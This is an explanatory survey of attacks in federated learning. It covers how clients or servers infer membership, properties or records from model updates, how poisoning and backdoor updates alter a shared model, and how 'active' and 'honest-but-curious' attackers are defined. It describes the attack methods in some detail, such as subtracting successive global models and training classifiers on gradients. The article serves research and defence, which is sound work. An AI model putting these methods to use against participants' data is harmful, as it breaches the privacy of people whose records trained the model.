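# Active and Passive Attacks in Federated Learning: Crafted Updates, Altered Training Data and Inference About Other Clients

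## How federated learning works and what an attacker can want from it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations that hold it. Each participant, called a client, trains the shared model on its own data and sends the result to a server. The server combines these results into an improved model and sends it out to clients for another round. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term and proposed the method for phones, where the useful data includes nearly everything people type.

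Federated learning is still used mainly on phones. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that Google now uses it for every production language model that it trains on user data for Gboard, its Android keyboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists other users: Apple for Siri's speech recognition, groups of hospitals with medical records, and banks that train a joint fraud detector.

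Clients keep their records, but each client computes its update (the gradient or changed parameters that it sends) from them, so the update contains some information about the records. So does the global model that every client then receives. The server also cannot check what data a client trained on. A dishonest client can therefore attack passively, by studying what it receives, or actively, by also tampering with what it sends.

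### Loss, gradient and gradient descent

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters. The loss measures how wrong the model's output is on a record, or on average over a batch of records. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction:

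w ← w − η · ∇L(b; w)

Here w is the parameters, b the batch, L the average loss on the batch, ∇L the gradient and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step many times with different batches. Inference from updates depends on the fact that different records give different gradients.

### One round of training

A round usually runs as follows.

1. The server selects some or all of the clients and sends them the current global model.
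2. Each selected client trains that model on its own data.
3. Each client sends back its update.
4. The server combines the updates into a new global model, with which the next round begins.

There are two standard schemes. In FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent) every client computes one gradient, and the server averages the gradients and takes the step itself:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · Σₖ (nₖ/n) · gₖ, where gₖ = ∇L(bₖ; wₜ)

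In this formula, wₜ is the global model in round t, bₖ is client k's batch, nₖ is the number of records client k contributes, n is the total number of records from all clients in the round, and Σₖ sums over those clients. Melis, Song and colleagues, in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, attacked a variant that adds up the gradients without the weights nₖ/n.

In federated averaging, or FedAvg, a client takes many steps before it reports back. It sends its whole locally trained model wₖ, and the server averages the models:

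wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · wₖ

A client with 600 records, batches of 10 and five passes over its data takes 300 steps between messages. Phones have spare computing power but slow connections, and McMahan and colleagues reduced the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 this way. A client can instead send only the change wₖ − wₜ, and the server gets the same model by adding the weighted average of the changes to wₜ.

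Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks fails when the networks start from different random parameters. But when McMahan and colleagues started two digit-recognition networks from the same parameters and trained them on different data, the averaged network had a lower loss on the full training set than either one alone. FedAvg meets this condition because all clients start each round from the same global model.

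In a simple example, the model has a single parameter w, which is its prediction for every record. The loss on a record x is ½(w − x)², so the gradient is w − x. Three clients start from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5, and each uses all its records in every step.

| Client | Records | Weight | Gradient at w = 0 | Model after one local step | Model after two local steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
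| A | 3 and 5 | 1/2 | −4 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 10 | 1/4 | −10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| C | 2 | 1/4 | −2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Weighted average | | | −5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |

Under FedSGD, the server averages the gradients to −5 and moves w from 0 to 2.5. Under FedAvg with one local step, it averages the three models and also gets 2.5. The two schemes always agree when clients take one local step, because each local model is wₜ − η · gₖ and the averaging weights add up to 1. With two local steps, FedAvg ends the round at 3.75, closer to the best value of 5, which is the mean of all four records. FedSGD would need a second round to reach 3.75.

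### What the server sees and what a client sees

In the one-step version of the example, the server receives the models of A, B and C separately. It knows the starting point and the learning rate, so it can run the calculation backwards. B's model moved from 0 to 5, which is half of the way to B's data, so the server can work out that B's only record is 10, even though B never sent it. This inversion is much harder with real networks, but *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks in which a server recovers clients' data from their gradients, with varying fidelity.

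Client C has less to go on. It receives the global model before and after the round, 0 and then 2.5, and if it knows the weights it can work out that its own share of the change was ¼ × 1 = 0.25. The other 2.25 came from A and B together. C cannot tell from this one number that A supplied 1 and B supplied 1.25. In general a client can compute

(wₜ₊₁ − wₜ) − (its own weighted change) = the sum of the other clients' weighted changes

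for each round it takes part in, as long as it also receives the model that comes out of that round. This is still a good deal more than an outsider gets from a finished model. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, note that attackers inside a federation can follow the model through many successive versions while it is still learning. A client also chooses its own upload, so it has some influence over the model that everyone receives next.

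Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. With it, the server in the example would learn the total, 2.5, but could no longer work out B's record. Every client receives this total with or without the protocol, so a curious client learns just as much.

Robust aggregation combines updates using a rule that limits the influence of outliers. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record, or one participant, can change the distribution of outputs, and developers usually achieve it by adding random noise. Support for these protections in common software is patchy. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, listed 14 federated-learning platforms and found robust aggregation rules in only three, while more than half of the industrial platforms lacked secure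 aggregation. A platform's features are only a rough guide to what operators run, though. Google, for example, built secure aggregation into its own system for phones.

### A few organisations or millions of phones

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) calls a federation "cross-silo" when its clients are organisations, typically 2 to 100 of them, and "cross-device" when they are phones or similar devices, possibly billions of them. An organisation can take part in every round, while a phone will probably take part only once in a given training task, alongside 50 to 5,000 others.

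Federated learning deployments differ widely in their number of clients. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes a federation of three US nuclear-security laboratories that trains large language models on proprietary data, and another across four government supercomputers. Daly and colleagues report that Google's older system trained a Japanese keyboard model with 6,500 phones in each of 3,000 rounds. Some 8.5 million phones contributed over 38 days, each taking part in a little over two rounds on average.

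Attacks are generally easier in a federation with few clients. With three equal clients, each supplies a third of the average, but with 6,500, any one client's contribution has almost no visible effect, whether it comes from a victim or an attacker. In a federation of two, a client can subtract its own change from the total and know that the remainder reflects the other participant's data. Melis and colleagues found that their inferences on image tasks became less reliable with more than about a dozen participants.

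An attacker in a large federation also has to wait for the server to select its clients. Chen and colleagues criticise attack studies for assuming that hostile clients can join whichever rounds they like. If the server picks a tenth of the clients at random each round, a given client has a one in 100,000 chance of taking part in five specific consecutive rounds. If the server selects ten clients from a pool of 100, an attacker would have to control roughly 70 of the 100 to be 99% certain that at least four of the ten are hostile.

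So attacks by a client look most promising in federations of organisations, but these are less common. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of such projects and concluded that adoption remains limited. The members also tend to know one another, and the interviewees mentioned legal contracts as one way to establish trust. A hospital or bank that attacked its partners would have much more to lose than the anonymous owner of a hacked phone.

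Google has moved some of its keyboard training to a design in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of computing updates. Only approved programs inside secure server hardware can decrypt the data. Daly and colleagues still call this federated learning, under a broader definition based on privacy principles. An attacker who controls a phone in this system has no gradient to manipulate and does not receive the model after each round, but can still upload misleading data.

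### What an attacker can want

Some attackers want to learn about other clients' data. The least ambitious of these attacks is membership inference, which means deciding whether a particular record was in the training data. Even this can cause harm. Melis and colleagues give the example of a model that hospitals train only on patients with a certain disease. Anyone who establishes that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

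Property inference means working out whether the training data has a trait that the model was not meant to learn. Suppose several clients together train a classifier to tell men from women in photographs. An attacker might find out that the people in another client's photos wear glasses, which is almost unrelated to the task, or detect the round in which a certain person first appears in those photos.

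In reconstruction, the attacker recovers an approximation of the training examples, as the server did with B's record. McMahan and colleagues warned of a simple case in the paper that introduced federated learning. If a model takes word counts as input and a phone sends the full gradient on its data, the non-zero entries reveal exactly which words the user has typed.

A useful model has to reveal something about the population behind its data, so a client can learn from it without breaching anyone's privacy. Melis and colleagues therefore count a leak as a breach only if the attacker learns more about the training records than about other members of the same class. For example, an attacker who extracts a generic female face from a gender classifier learns which features the classifier associates with women, but not whether any particular woman's photo was in the training data.

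Other attackers want to change the global model's behaviour, which they can do by sending crafted updates or training on altered data. This is called poisoning. Some want to lower the model's accuracy, which researchers often call a Byzantine attack. A bank in a joint fraud-detection project could send updates that make the shared detector miss fraud at every member bank. The same bank could instead plant a chosen behaviour, known as a backdoor. The detector would then perform normally in tests but approve any payment with a certain phrase in the reference field. A backdoor is harder to notice because overall accuracy hardly changes. An active attacker can also alter the model purely to learn more about other clients' data.

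### How researchers score an attack

Membership and property inference both give a yes-or-no answer, and three measures of success are common. The simplest is the attack's accuracy on a balanced test set, in which half of the records were in the training data (members) and half were not. Random guessing gives 50%. The attack's accuracy is separate from the model's performance on its own task.

Most attacks produce a score, and the attacker answers "yes" when it is above some threshold. AUC (area under the curve) evaluates the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

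Both measures can hide how reliable an attack's "yes" is, which is what matters most to a victim. Among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, a loose attack might flag 600 members and 400 non-members, while a strict attack flags 201 members and one non-member. Both attacks have an accuracy of 60%, but only 60% of those flagged by the loose attack are members, compared with more than 99% for the strict attack.

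The contrast grows when members are rare, as they usually are in practice. If 1,000 of 100,000 candidates were members, the loose attack would flag 600 members and 39,600 non-members, so fewer than 2% of the candidates it flagged would be members. For the strict attack, the figure would be about 67%.

For this reason, *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued for reporting an attack's true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags by mistake. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the strict attack has a true-positive rate of 20.1%. The loose attack makes 400 times as many mistakes, so it cannot be scored at that rate without a stricter threshold. Most earlier attacks did poorly in the paper's tests on this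 measure. Its own method, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), was ten times as powerful at low false-positive rates.

LiRA also shows how an attacker can keep false positives low. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes two versions of the attack. In the one that needs less computation, the attacker trains substitute models without the target record and measures how confident each one is in the record's correct label. These measurements show what confidence to expect if the record was not in the training data. The attacker then measures the real model's confidence and concludes that the record was in its training data only if, say, fewer than one in 1,000 models that had never trained on the record would be that confident.

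## What a client can learn by watching

A passive attacker trains honestly on its own data, sends a genuine update and keeps a copy of every global model it receives. It analyzes these copies on its own computer, so the server has nothing unusual to detect. The attacker has two kinds of evidence about other clients' records. The change in the global model over a round reflects the records they trained on in that round, and the model tends to fit those records better than records it was not trained on.

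### Subtracting successive models

Client C in the earlier example was left with a single number after subtracting its own contribution. The remainder from a text model can reveal much more. Suppose three clients with equal amounts of data train a model that predicts a review's score from its text. The model stores a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each word, and training adjusts these numbers like any other parameters. In this example, each embedding is one number.

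| Word | Before the round | After the round | Change | Attacker's weighted change | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.40 | 0.46 | +0.06 | 0 | +0.06 |
| knee | −0.10 | −0.16 | −0.06 | 0 | −0.06 |
| rash | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| pizza | 0.70 | 0.73 | +0.03 | +0.03 | 0 |
| great | 0.55 | 0.49 | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

The attacker trained on a review containing "pizza" and "great". Its training moved the numbers for those words by +0.09 and −0.06, and the server's averaging divided both changes by three. Once the attacker removes its own share, it can see that the other two clients trained on text with the words "doctor", "knee" and "great". They probably did not use "rash" or "pizza", though their changes to a word could have cancelled out exactly. This is very unlikely with real embeddings, which have a hundred or more numbers per word. The attacker still doesn't know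 whether one client wrote about both a doctor and a knee or each client wrote about one of them.

The training scheme determines how much detail the remainder contains. Under FedSGD with two participants, it is the gradient on a single batch of the other participant's records, multiplied by a known constant. With more participants, it combines the gradients on one batch from each other participant. Under FedAvg, it mixes the effects of records from each other client's whole dataset.

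### Why the remainder carries information

A neural network processes a record in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, called features, and multiplies them by its weights to produce the input for the next layer. If h is the list of features, W the weights and z = Wh the layer's output, the gradient of the loss E with respect to the weights is

∂E/∂W = (∂E/∂z) · hᵀ

The term ∂E/∂z is the error that training passes back from the layer above. Each entry in the gradient is therefore one error multiplied by one feature. For example, if the features are (2, 0, 1) and the errors are (0.5, −1), the gradient has two rows:

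(1, 0, 0.5) and (−2, 0, −1)

Both rows are multiples of the feature list, so anyone who sees this gradient can tell that the middle feature was zero and the first was twice as large as the third. For a batch, the gradient is the average of such products, so it mixes the features of different records but still depends on them.

Embeddings are an extreme case of the same formula. The input is 1 for each word that is present and 0 for every other word. Multiplying the error by 0 gives 0, so only the rows for words in the batch change, as in the table above. Melis and colleagues also tested a model whose vocabulary was 30,000 places in New York instead of words.

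In an image model the features are harder to interpret, but they can still depend on traits that have nothing to do with the model's task. Melis and colleagues plotted the internal values of a network they had trained to tell men from women. In the three lower layers, photos of Black people formed their own groups. The photos grouped by gender only in the final layer. The labels for race and gender were almost uncorrelated in this dataset (−0.005), so race was of no use for the task, but the network's features and gradients still reflected it.

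### Matching a record against the words in an update

When a model uses word embeddings, an attacker can infer membership without machine learning. In each round, the attacker lists the words whose embeddings other clients changed. To test a record, it checks whether all of the record's words appear together in at least one of these lists. A record the victim trained on always passes this test, so the only errors are false positives, which occur when a batch contains all of a record's words but not the record itself.

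Melis and colleagues ran this test with two participants over 3,000 rounds and measured its precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct. On lists of places people had visited, precision fell from 0.99 with batches of 100 people's lists to 0.91 with batches of 500 and 0.62 with batches of 2,000. On reviews of health services, it fell from 0.92 with batches of 32 reviews to 0.62 with batches of 512. Always answering "yes" gives a precision of 0.5 when half the test set are members.

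The attack is nearly perfect on small batches but of little use on large ones. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) makes this objection and adds that the attack works only on models with explicit embeddings. FedAvg makes the attack harder still, because one update covers every word in a client's dataset.

### Inferring a property with a trained classifier

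To find out whether another client's photos show people with glasses, an attacker has to learn what gradients from such photos look like, because looking for non-zero entries isn't enough. Melis and colleagues' method relies on data the attacker already holds, called auxiliary data.

1. The attacker collects photos with glasses and photos without. They should come from the same classes as the victim's data (men and women, for a gender classifier), but they need not include any of the victim's photos.
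2. In each round, it receives the global model, trains on its own data as usual and sends a genuine update.
3. On the side, it uses the same global model to compute one gradient on a batch with glasses and another on a batch without. It keeps both, labelled, and sends neither.
4. Once it has enough examples, it trains an ordinary classifier to tell the two kinds of gradient apart. For images, a random forest (a vote among 50 decision trees) did best.
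5. It subtracts successive global models and its own contribution, then runs the classifier on the remainder. The output is a score between 0 and 1 for that round. To judge the victim's whole dataset, it averages the scores over all the rounds.

Real models have so many parameters that the attacker first shrinks each gradient by dividing it into small blocks and keeping the largest value in each. Training the classifier took less than a minute on average and did not require a graphics processor.

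The method works because the attacker knows the exact model the victim started from. It can simulate the victim's training on data it chooses, and the simulated gradients differ from the real ones only because the records differ. When there are several other clients, the attacker has to simulate their combined update, with the property present in only one contribution.

Melis and colleagues first tested this with two participants on a dataset of 13,233 face photos. They tried 16 combinations of a main task and a hidden property, such as gender and sunglasses, and got AUCs between 0.91 and 1.0. The conditions were favourable, though, because half of the victim's batches contained only photos with the property and the other half contained none.

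The attack was also tested on batches in which only some of the records had the property. On another set of face photos, the attacker looked for five particular people. For three of them, the AUC was above 0.8 when the person appeared in half of the photos in a batch. The attack worked better on text. It could identify who had written reviews with an AUC above 0.95 when that person had written just 30% of the batch, presumably because people tend to favour certain words.

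Since the attacker gets a score for every round, it can also follow changes over time. In one experiment of 2,500 rounds, the researchers added photos of one person to the victim's data during rounds 0 to 500 and 1,500 to 2,000. The classifier's scores for that person were highest in those rounds. Scores for someone who never appeared stayed very low throughout. An attacker who knows the dates of the rounds could match such a change to a trip or a new relationship.

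A model that performs well on new data can still leak information. In a test on student essays and reviews, the attack inferred the author's gender with an AUC of 0.98 after only two passes over the data, even though the shared model was not overfitted.

### More participants, weaker signals

All these results come from two-party training, in which the remainder belongs entirely to the victim. Melis and colleagues then split the data among 4 to 30 participants and gave records with the property only to the attacker and the victim. With 12 participants, the victim supplied just one of the 11 gradients in the remainder, and the AUC on face photos was still around 0.8. The AUC fell as they added more participants. Some review authors remained easy to identify even with 30 participants, probably because no one else used the same combinations of words.

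With FedAvg, the attack clearly failed for some people. The researchers trained with three and with five participants and looked for one person in the photos. In eight trials, 80% of one participant's photos showed the person, and in another eight, none did. For two people, the scores were much higher when the person was present, but classifiers trained in the same way could not detect two others. The attack depends on the network having features that distinguish the person, and a passive attacker can do nothing if the network lacks them.

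### Testing how well the model fits a record

Nasr and colleagues based their membership attack on the global model. The attacker computes the loss gradient on a candidate record and checks whether the gradient is suspiciously small.

Gradient descent settles where the average gradient over the training records is zero, but the gradients on individual records can still be large if they cancel out. In the one-parameter example, the best value of w is 5, where the gradients on the records 3, 5, 10 and 2 are 2, 0, −5 and 3, which add up to zero.

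A network with millions of parameters can fit nearly all its training records individually, so the gradients on these records shrink during training. Training shrinks the gradient on any other record only to the extent that the record resembles the training data. When Nasr and colleagues trained a network on shopping records, the gradients in its last layer shrank steadily on the training records but not on other records.

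Another comparison used two image models trained centrally on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photos in 100 classes. The gap between performance on training images and new images was similar for both models, but the attack was 74.3% accurate on the one with 25.6 million parameters and 64.3% accurate on the one with 1.7 million. This fits the explanation that the larger model's size made the attack more accurate, though two models are too few to prove it.

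In a federation, the attacker saves several versions of the global model and computes the candidate record's gradient, loss and internal values on each of them. It feeds these into a neural network that outputs the probability that the record was a member of the training data. The attacker needs the exact record, as well as examples to train its network on. In their federated tests on CIFAR-100, Nasr and colleagues trained the attack on 15,000 known members, half as many records as each participant held. A version for attackers who don't know any members did nearly as well against centrally trained models, with an accuracy of 71.2% on the larger image model.

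A client's accuracy fell quickly as the federation grew:

| Participants, including the attacker | Accuracy of the passive client |
|---|---|
| 2 | 89.0% |
| 3 | 78.1% |
| 4 | 76.7% |
| 5 | 67.2% |

With five participants, more than half of the advantage over guessing was gone. The exact figures deserve some caution, because elsewhere the paper reports an accuracy of 73.1% for four participants on the same task. CIFAR-100 was also too small to give everyone separate data, so some records belonged to several participants. On datasets without this overlap, a client among four participants reached 62.4% accuracy with hospital records and 65.8% with shopping records.

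The server did better because it receives each participant's model separately. With four participants on CIFAR-100, it reached 85.1%, compared with 73.1% for a client. (Nasr and colleagues also tested active versions, which raise the model's loss on the candidate record.)

### Stronger attacks, mostly for the server

The studies by Melis and Nasr and their colleagues are early ones. Some newer attacks can flag members with almost no mistakes, but the best of them need information that a client does not have.

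In *FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is a server that follows the protocol but studies every client's update. LiRA needs substitute models that never trained on the target record, and training them takes a lot of computation and suitable data. FedMIA uses the other clients' updates instead. If no two clients hold the same record, at most one of them can have trained on it, so the rest show what an update looks like without it.

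In each round, the server computes the gradient on the target record and measures how closely each client's update points in the same direction (the cosine similarity). It sets aside extreme values among the non-target clients, since one of them may hold the record. From the rest it takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ, and computes

Λₜ = Φ((Mₜ − μₜ)/σₜ)

Here Mₜ is the suspected client's similarity in round t, and Φ is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies below a given number of standard deviations above its mean. If the other clients' similarities average 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.01, a suspected client that scores 0.04 is three standard deviations above the mean, so Λₜ is about 0.999. Λₜ will vary between high and low across rounds and average about 0.5 if the client doesn't have the record, but should stay high if it does. The server therefore averages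 Λₜ over all rounds and outputs "member" if the result is above a threshold.

On CIFAR-100, with ten clients and 300 rounds, FedMIA had an AUC of 0.89. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 67% of members, compared with 55% for the best earlier method and 0.2% for an attack that uses only the loss. On one set of skin-disease photos, it identified about 32% to 62% of members, depending on the network. Against image generators, it identified no more than 4.5%.

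Having more participants weakens a client's attack, but it strengthened FedMIA in tests with up to 30 clients because the server had more updates to compare. A client can't use the same method because it has only one remainder per round and no separate updates to compare it with. Secure aggregation puts the server in much the same position, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it blocks their attack.

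Other recent results are also weaker evidence of what a client can learn than they seem. In *United We Defend*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran seven passive attacks on an undefended federation of ten clients and found AUCs from 0.65 to 0.89. All seven use trends over many rounds. The strongest, SeqMIA, tracks several measures of a model's confidence and error over time and feeds them into a neural network. The study applied SeqMIA and the two versions of FedMIA to individual clients' models.

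Some of the other attacks use simpler trends, such as how quickly the loss on a record falls. A client could calculate these from successive global models, but it could hardly have matched the published scores. The attacks had to tell whether a record belonged to one particular client, and 9,000 of the 10,000 non-members came from other clients' training data. When the data is spread evenly, a global model fits all the clients' records about equally well. Even a client that could perfectly separate records used in the federation from those outside it would have to guess which client a record came from, so its AUC would be only 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Ruling out its own records would raise that to 0.6.

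A client can more realistically try to find out whether anyone in the federation used a particular record. *Res-MIA* (2026) describes such an attack, which needs only the final global model. It relies on image resolution and doesn't require training an attack model. A client can also test for a person instead of a single record. The review *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) reports that changes in the global model's loss can reveal whether someone's data contributed to training. This is useful when several hospitals hold records of the same patient.

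### Tracing a finding to one client

With more than two participants, the attacker might learn that someone trained on photos of a certain person, but not which client it was or whether there were several. Melis and colleagues point out that this can still be a serious breach, since the person in the photos loses privacy whichever client has them.

In a small federation, an attacker might narrow down which client has data about a person by knowing which of the other members has met them. Timing can also help. In one of Melis and colleagues' experiments, a new participant with photos of a certain person joined after 250 rounds. The attacker's scores rose from around 0 to almost 1 immediately afterwards, suggesting that the newcomer had the photos.

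Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, turned this idea into a general method. It works on combined updates alone, provided that the observer knows who took part in each round. Imagine a calculation that gives 1 for an update based on the target record and 0 for any other. If the calculation is linear, applying it to a sum of updates gives the same result as applying it to each one and adding up the answers. Suppose two of three clients take part in each round, with these results:

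A + B = 1
A + C = 1
B + C = 0

Only client A can have the record. Real updates are far noisier, so Kerkouche and colleagues trained a new linear test on auxiliary data for every round. They then looked for the assignment of the record to clients that best fit all the totals together.

The tests used 50 clients, of whom five had the target record and ten took part in each round. The measure was F1, which combines precision with the share of true holders found and has a maximum of 1. The two reported peaks for membership were 0.79 and 0.86. The method took about 100 rounds to settle. It did worse as clients' datasets grew, and some tests gave each client as few as 25 images, so a record among thousands would be much harder to trace.

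Their formal analysis treats the server as the observer, although they note that a client could do the same. The client would need every round's global model and a list of participants, and phones normally receive neither. Organisations in a small federation might have both. But if they all take part in every round, each equation has the same unknowns on its left-hand side, so no number of rounds can separate them.

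A more basic limit on passive attacks is the need for auxiliary data. Photos of people with and without glasses are easy to find, but an attacker looking for a particular person needs photos of that person, and one trying to recognise an author needs a good sample of their writing. Even with this data, a passive attacker can detect only what the shared model happens to represent. An active attacker can train the model to distinguish data that has the property it wants to find from data that doesn't.

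## What makes an attack active

Suppose a client secretly trains the shared model to distinguish photos of people with glasses from photos of people without. Its updates have the right format and come from real training on real photos. Nasr et al. and Melis et al. would both call this client active, but they define the term differently, and the choice of definition affects which attacks a defence covers.

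Nasr and colleagues call an attacker active if it tampers with the parameters it sends. An active client modifies its upload, and an active server modifies the global model before passing it on. A passive attacker sees only the results of genuine training.

Melis and colleagues distinguish active from passive attackers by whether they change the training procedure. Their active attacker trains on a second task alongside the shared one and uploads the result. They nevertheless describe this attacker as "honest-but-curious", a term from cryptography for a party that sends only messages the protocol allows but tries to learn from those it receives. They argue that such a party can still choose the values it puts into the computation.

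Other researchers treat "honest-but-curious" as a synonym for passive. *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (Diana, Marfoq and colleagues, 2024) does this and calls active attackers "malicious". The labels differ even for the same type of attack. In a GAN (generative adversarial network) attack, a client uses the shared model to train an image generator until its pictures resemble another client's data. In one version, the client also gives the generated pictures wrong labels and trains on them, which makes the victim's updates more revealing. Melis and colleagues call that attack active, and so does *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies* (Enthoven and Al-Ars, 2020). But *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes clients in GAN-based attacks as honest-but-curious. A defense said to protect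 against honest-but-curious clients may therefore not protect against a client that alters its training.

### What honest-but-curious means in cryptography

Cryptographers study how several parties can compute something from their private data without revealing more than the result. *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (Lindell and Pinkas, 2009) explains the standard test for such a protocol. The test compares the protocol with an ideal world in which every party gives its input to someone completely trustworthy, who computes the result and gives each party its output. The protocol is secure if an attacker can do no more harm with it than in the ideal world, where a dishonest party can only choose its input.

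This freedom can be enough to learn a secret. Suppose two hospitals want to know whether they have both seen a certain rare disease. Each tells the trusted person "yes" or "no", and the trusted person replies "both" or "not both". A hospital that hasn't seen the disease and answers truthfully always hears "not both", so it learns nothing about the other. If it falsely answers "yes", the reply reveals whether the other hospital has seen a case. This happens even though the trusted person makes no mistake, and no cryptographic protocol can prevent it, because a protocol can only imitate the trusted person.

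In federated learning, the clients' updates are the inputs and the new global model is the output. Secure aggregation adds up crafted updates in the same way as genuine ones.

Whether the lying hospital counts as honest-but-curious depends on the definition. *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security* (Hazay and Lindell, 2010) distinguishes semi-honest (or honest-but-curious) parties, which follow the protocol but try to learn more than they should, from malicious parties, which can deviate from it at will. Under the usual definition, a semi-honest party has to use the input it received, so the lying hospital doesn't qualify.

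Hazay and Lindell propose letting semi-honest parties change their inputs, because under the usual definition a protocol can be secure against malicious parties but not against semi-honest ones, even though the second requirement looks easier to meet. Suppose two hospitals want to check whether both have seen a disease. Only the first is supposed to get the result, and the second sends it a "yes" or "no" about its own cases. A malicious first hospital could have obtained this answer in the ideal world by lying about its input, so the protocol is secure against malicious parties. But a semi-honest first hospital that hasn't seen the disease should learn nothing about the second, so the protocol isn't secure against semi-honest parties. If semi-honest parties could also lie about their inputs, the protocol would be secure against both.

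Melis and colleagues' claim that their active attacker is honest-but-curious therefore fits the modified definition better than the usual one. Whether it holds also depends on what counts as a client's input. If the input is the finished update, any list of numbers of the right length is allowed, so even a client that reverses its update and multiplies it by ten would be honest-but-curious. The term would then cover nearly every attack by a client and indicate little about how dangerous a client is. If the input is the training data and the protocol prescribes how to train on it, a client with false labels would still qualify, but one with a second training objective would not.

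Cryptographers also have a category between passive and active attackers. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* introduces a model for parties willing to cheat only if they are unlikely to be caught. This may describe a dishonest hospital or bank well.

### Three separate questions

It is clearer to describe an attack by the attacker's position and goal and by what the attacker changes. Enthoven and Al-Ars use a similar scheme, which separates position and goal from whether the attacker is active.

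A client is active if it changes its data (by giving photos false labels, for example), its training objective or its finished update in order to influence the global model. The definitions in Nasr et al. and Melis et al. don't clearly cover altered data, because a client can train exactly as prescribed on false records and upload the genuine result.

Enthoven and Al-Ars point out that a client may also be able to increase its weight in the average by overstating how much data it has. In the one-parameter example, client C has one of the four records, and the global model after one local step is 2.5. If C claims to have 97 records, its weight rises from 25% to 97% and the global model becomes 1.06, almost the same as C's own model of 1.

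Whether an attack is active does not depend on the attacker's goal. An attacker can make the same change to learn about other clients or to alter the model's behaviour, and a harmless client can make it by accident. The table applies the three questions to some difficult cases, all involving clients.

| Client | What it changes | What it wants | Kind of attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on a second objective to detect glasses in others' photos | Objective | Information | Active |
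| Has wrong labels by accident | Data | Nothing improper | None |
| Joins to get the model and trains honestly | Nothing | The model | None, or passive if it also studies the model for others' data |
| Joins to get the model and sends back a fake update | Update | The model without the work | Neither active nor passive |
| Mislabels a record on purpose to find out whether others have it | Data | Information | Active |
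| Reverses its update to make others' data easier to reconstruct | Update | Information | Active |

Accidental errors can look like an attack. If client B mistypes its only record as 100 instead of 10, its local model becomes 50 and the global model 13.75. A saboteur could send the server the same 50. Lindell and Pinkas note that research on distributed computing has traditionally dealt with crashes and other accidental faults, while secure computation deals with deliberate attacks. A rule that limits outliers gives some protection against both, but only an attacker will study the rule and choose a value just inside the limit.

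The client that mislabels a record on purpose also trains in the normal way, so checking its training procedure would not detect the attack. Yue and colleagues cite earlier work in which false labels made a model memorise a victim's records as outliers. The attacker must already have the exact record, and wants to know whether someone else trained on it. The attacker differs from the careless client only in why the label is wrong and how it uses the global model afterwards.

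A client that joins only to get the model has no reason to look at anyone's data, but it might avoid the work of training by returning the global model unchanged. If client C did this in the example, the global model would be 2.25 after the round instead of 2.5. This would slow training slightly, but only as a side effect. Such a client cheats its partners, but it doesn't attack their privacy or try to change the model's behaviour.

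### A saboteur that wants information

Research on sabotage has mostly ignored privacy. Enthoven and Al-Ars wrote in 2020 that researchers generally didn't assume attacks on a model's behaviour violated other clients' privacy. Work on robust aggregation measures how much an attack slows training or reduces accuracy.

Yue and colleagues defined an attacker that falls between the two fields, called the maliciously curious client. It manipulates its own updates to make it easier to reconstruct other clients' training data. It works alone and keeps to the agreed model architecture. It knows the global model, the number of clients and the batch size, but has no access to other clients' data or individual updates. If the server excludes it, it may rejoin under another identity. This is plausible for someone with many phones, but hardly plausible for a hospital under contract with its partners.

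To the server, this client looks like an ordinary saboteur. It might reverse the direction of its update, send random numbers or train on images with a planted pattern. The reason for doing so comes from a theoretical bound on the reconstruction error, which is lower for a poorly trained model. By holding back the training, the client hopes to keep the model in a state where updates reveal more. (The experiments found lower reconstruction errors with all three kinds of sabotage than with passive listening.)

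The maliciously curious client can tamper with its update as freely as the attackers in studies of robust aggregation, but it knows less. Many of those studies assume that the attacker can already see honest clients' data or gradients, which would leave little privacy to attack. They also often assume that several attackers work together. The maliciously curious client can do more than a passive client, but the server may detect its updates and filter them out.

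Yue and colleagues' claim to be the first to analyse such a threat is true only in a narrow sense. Nasr and colleagues had already studied an active client that tampers with its updates to learn about others' data. That client tests whether others trained on a record it already has, while the maliciously curious client tries to recover records it has never seen.

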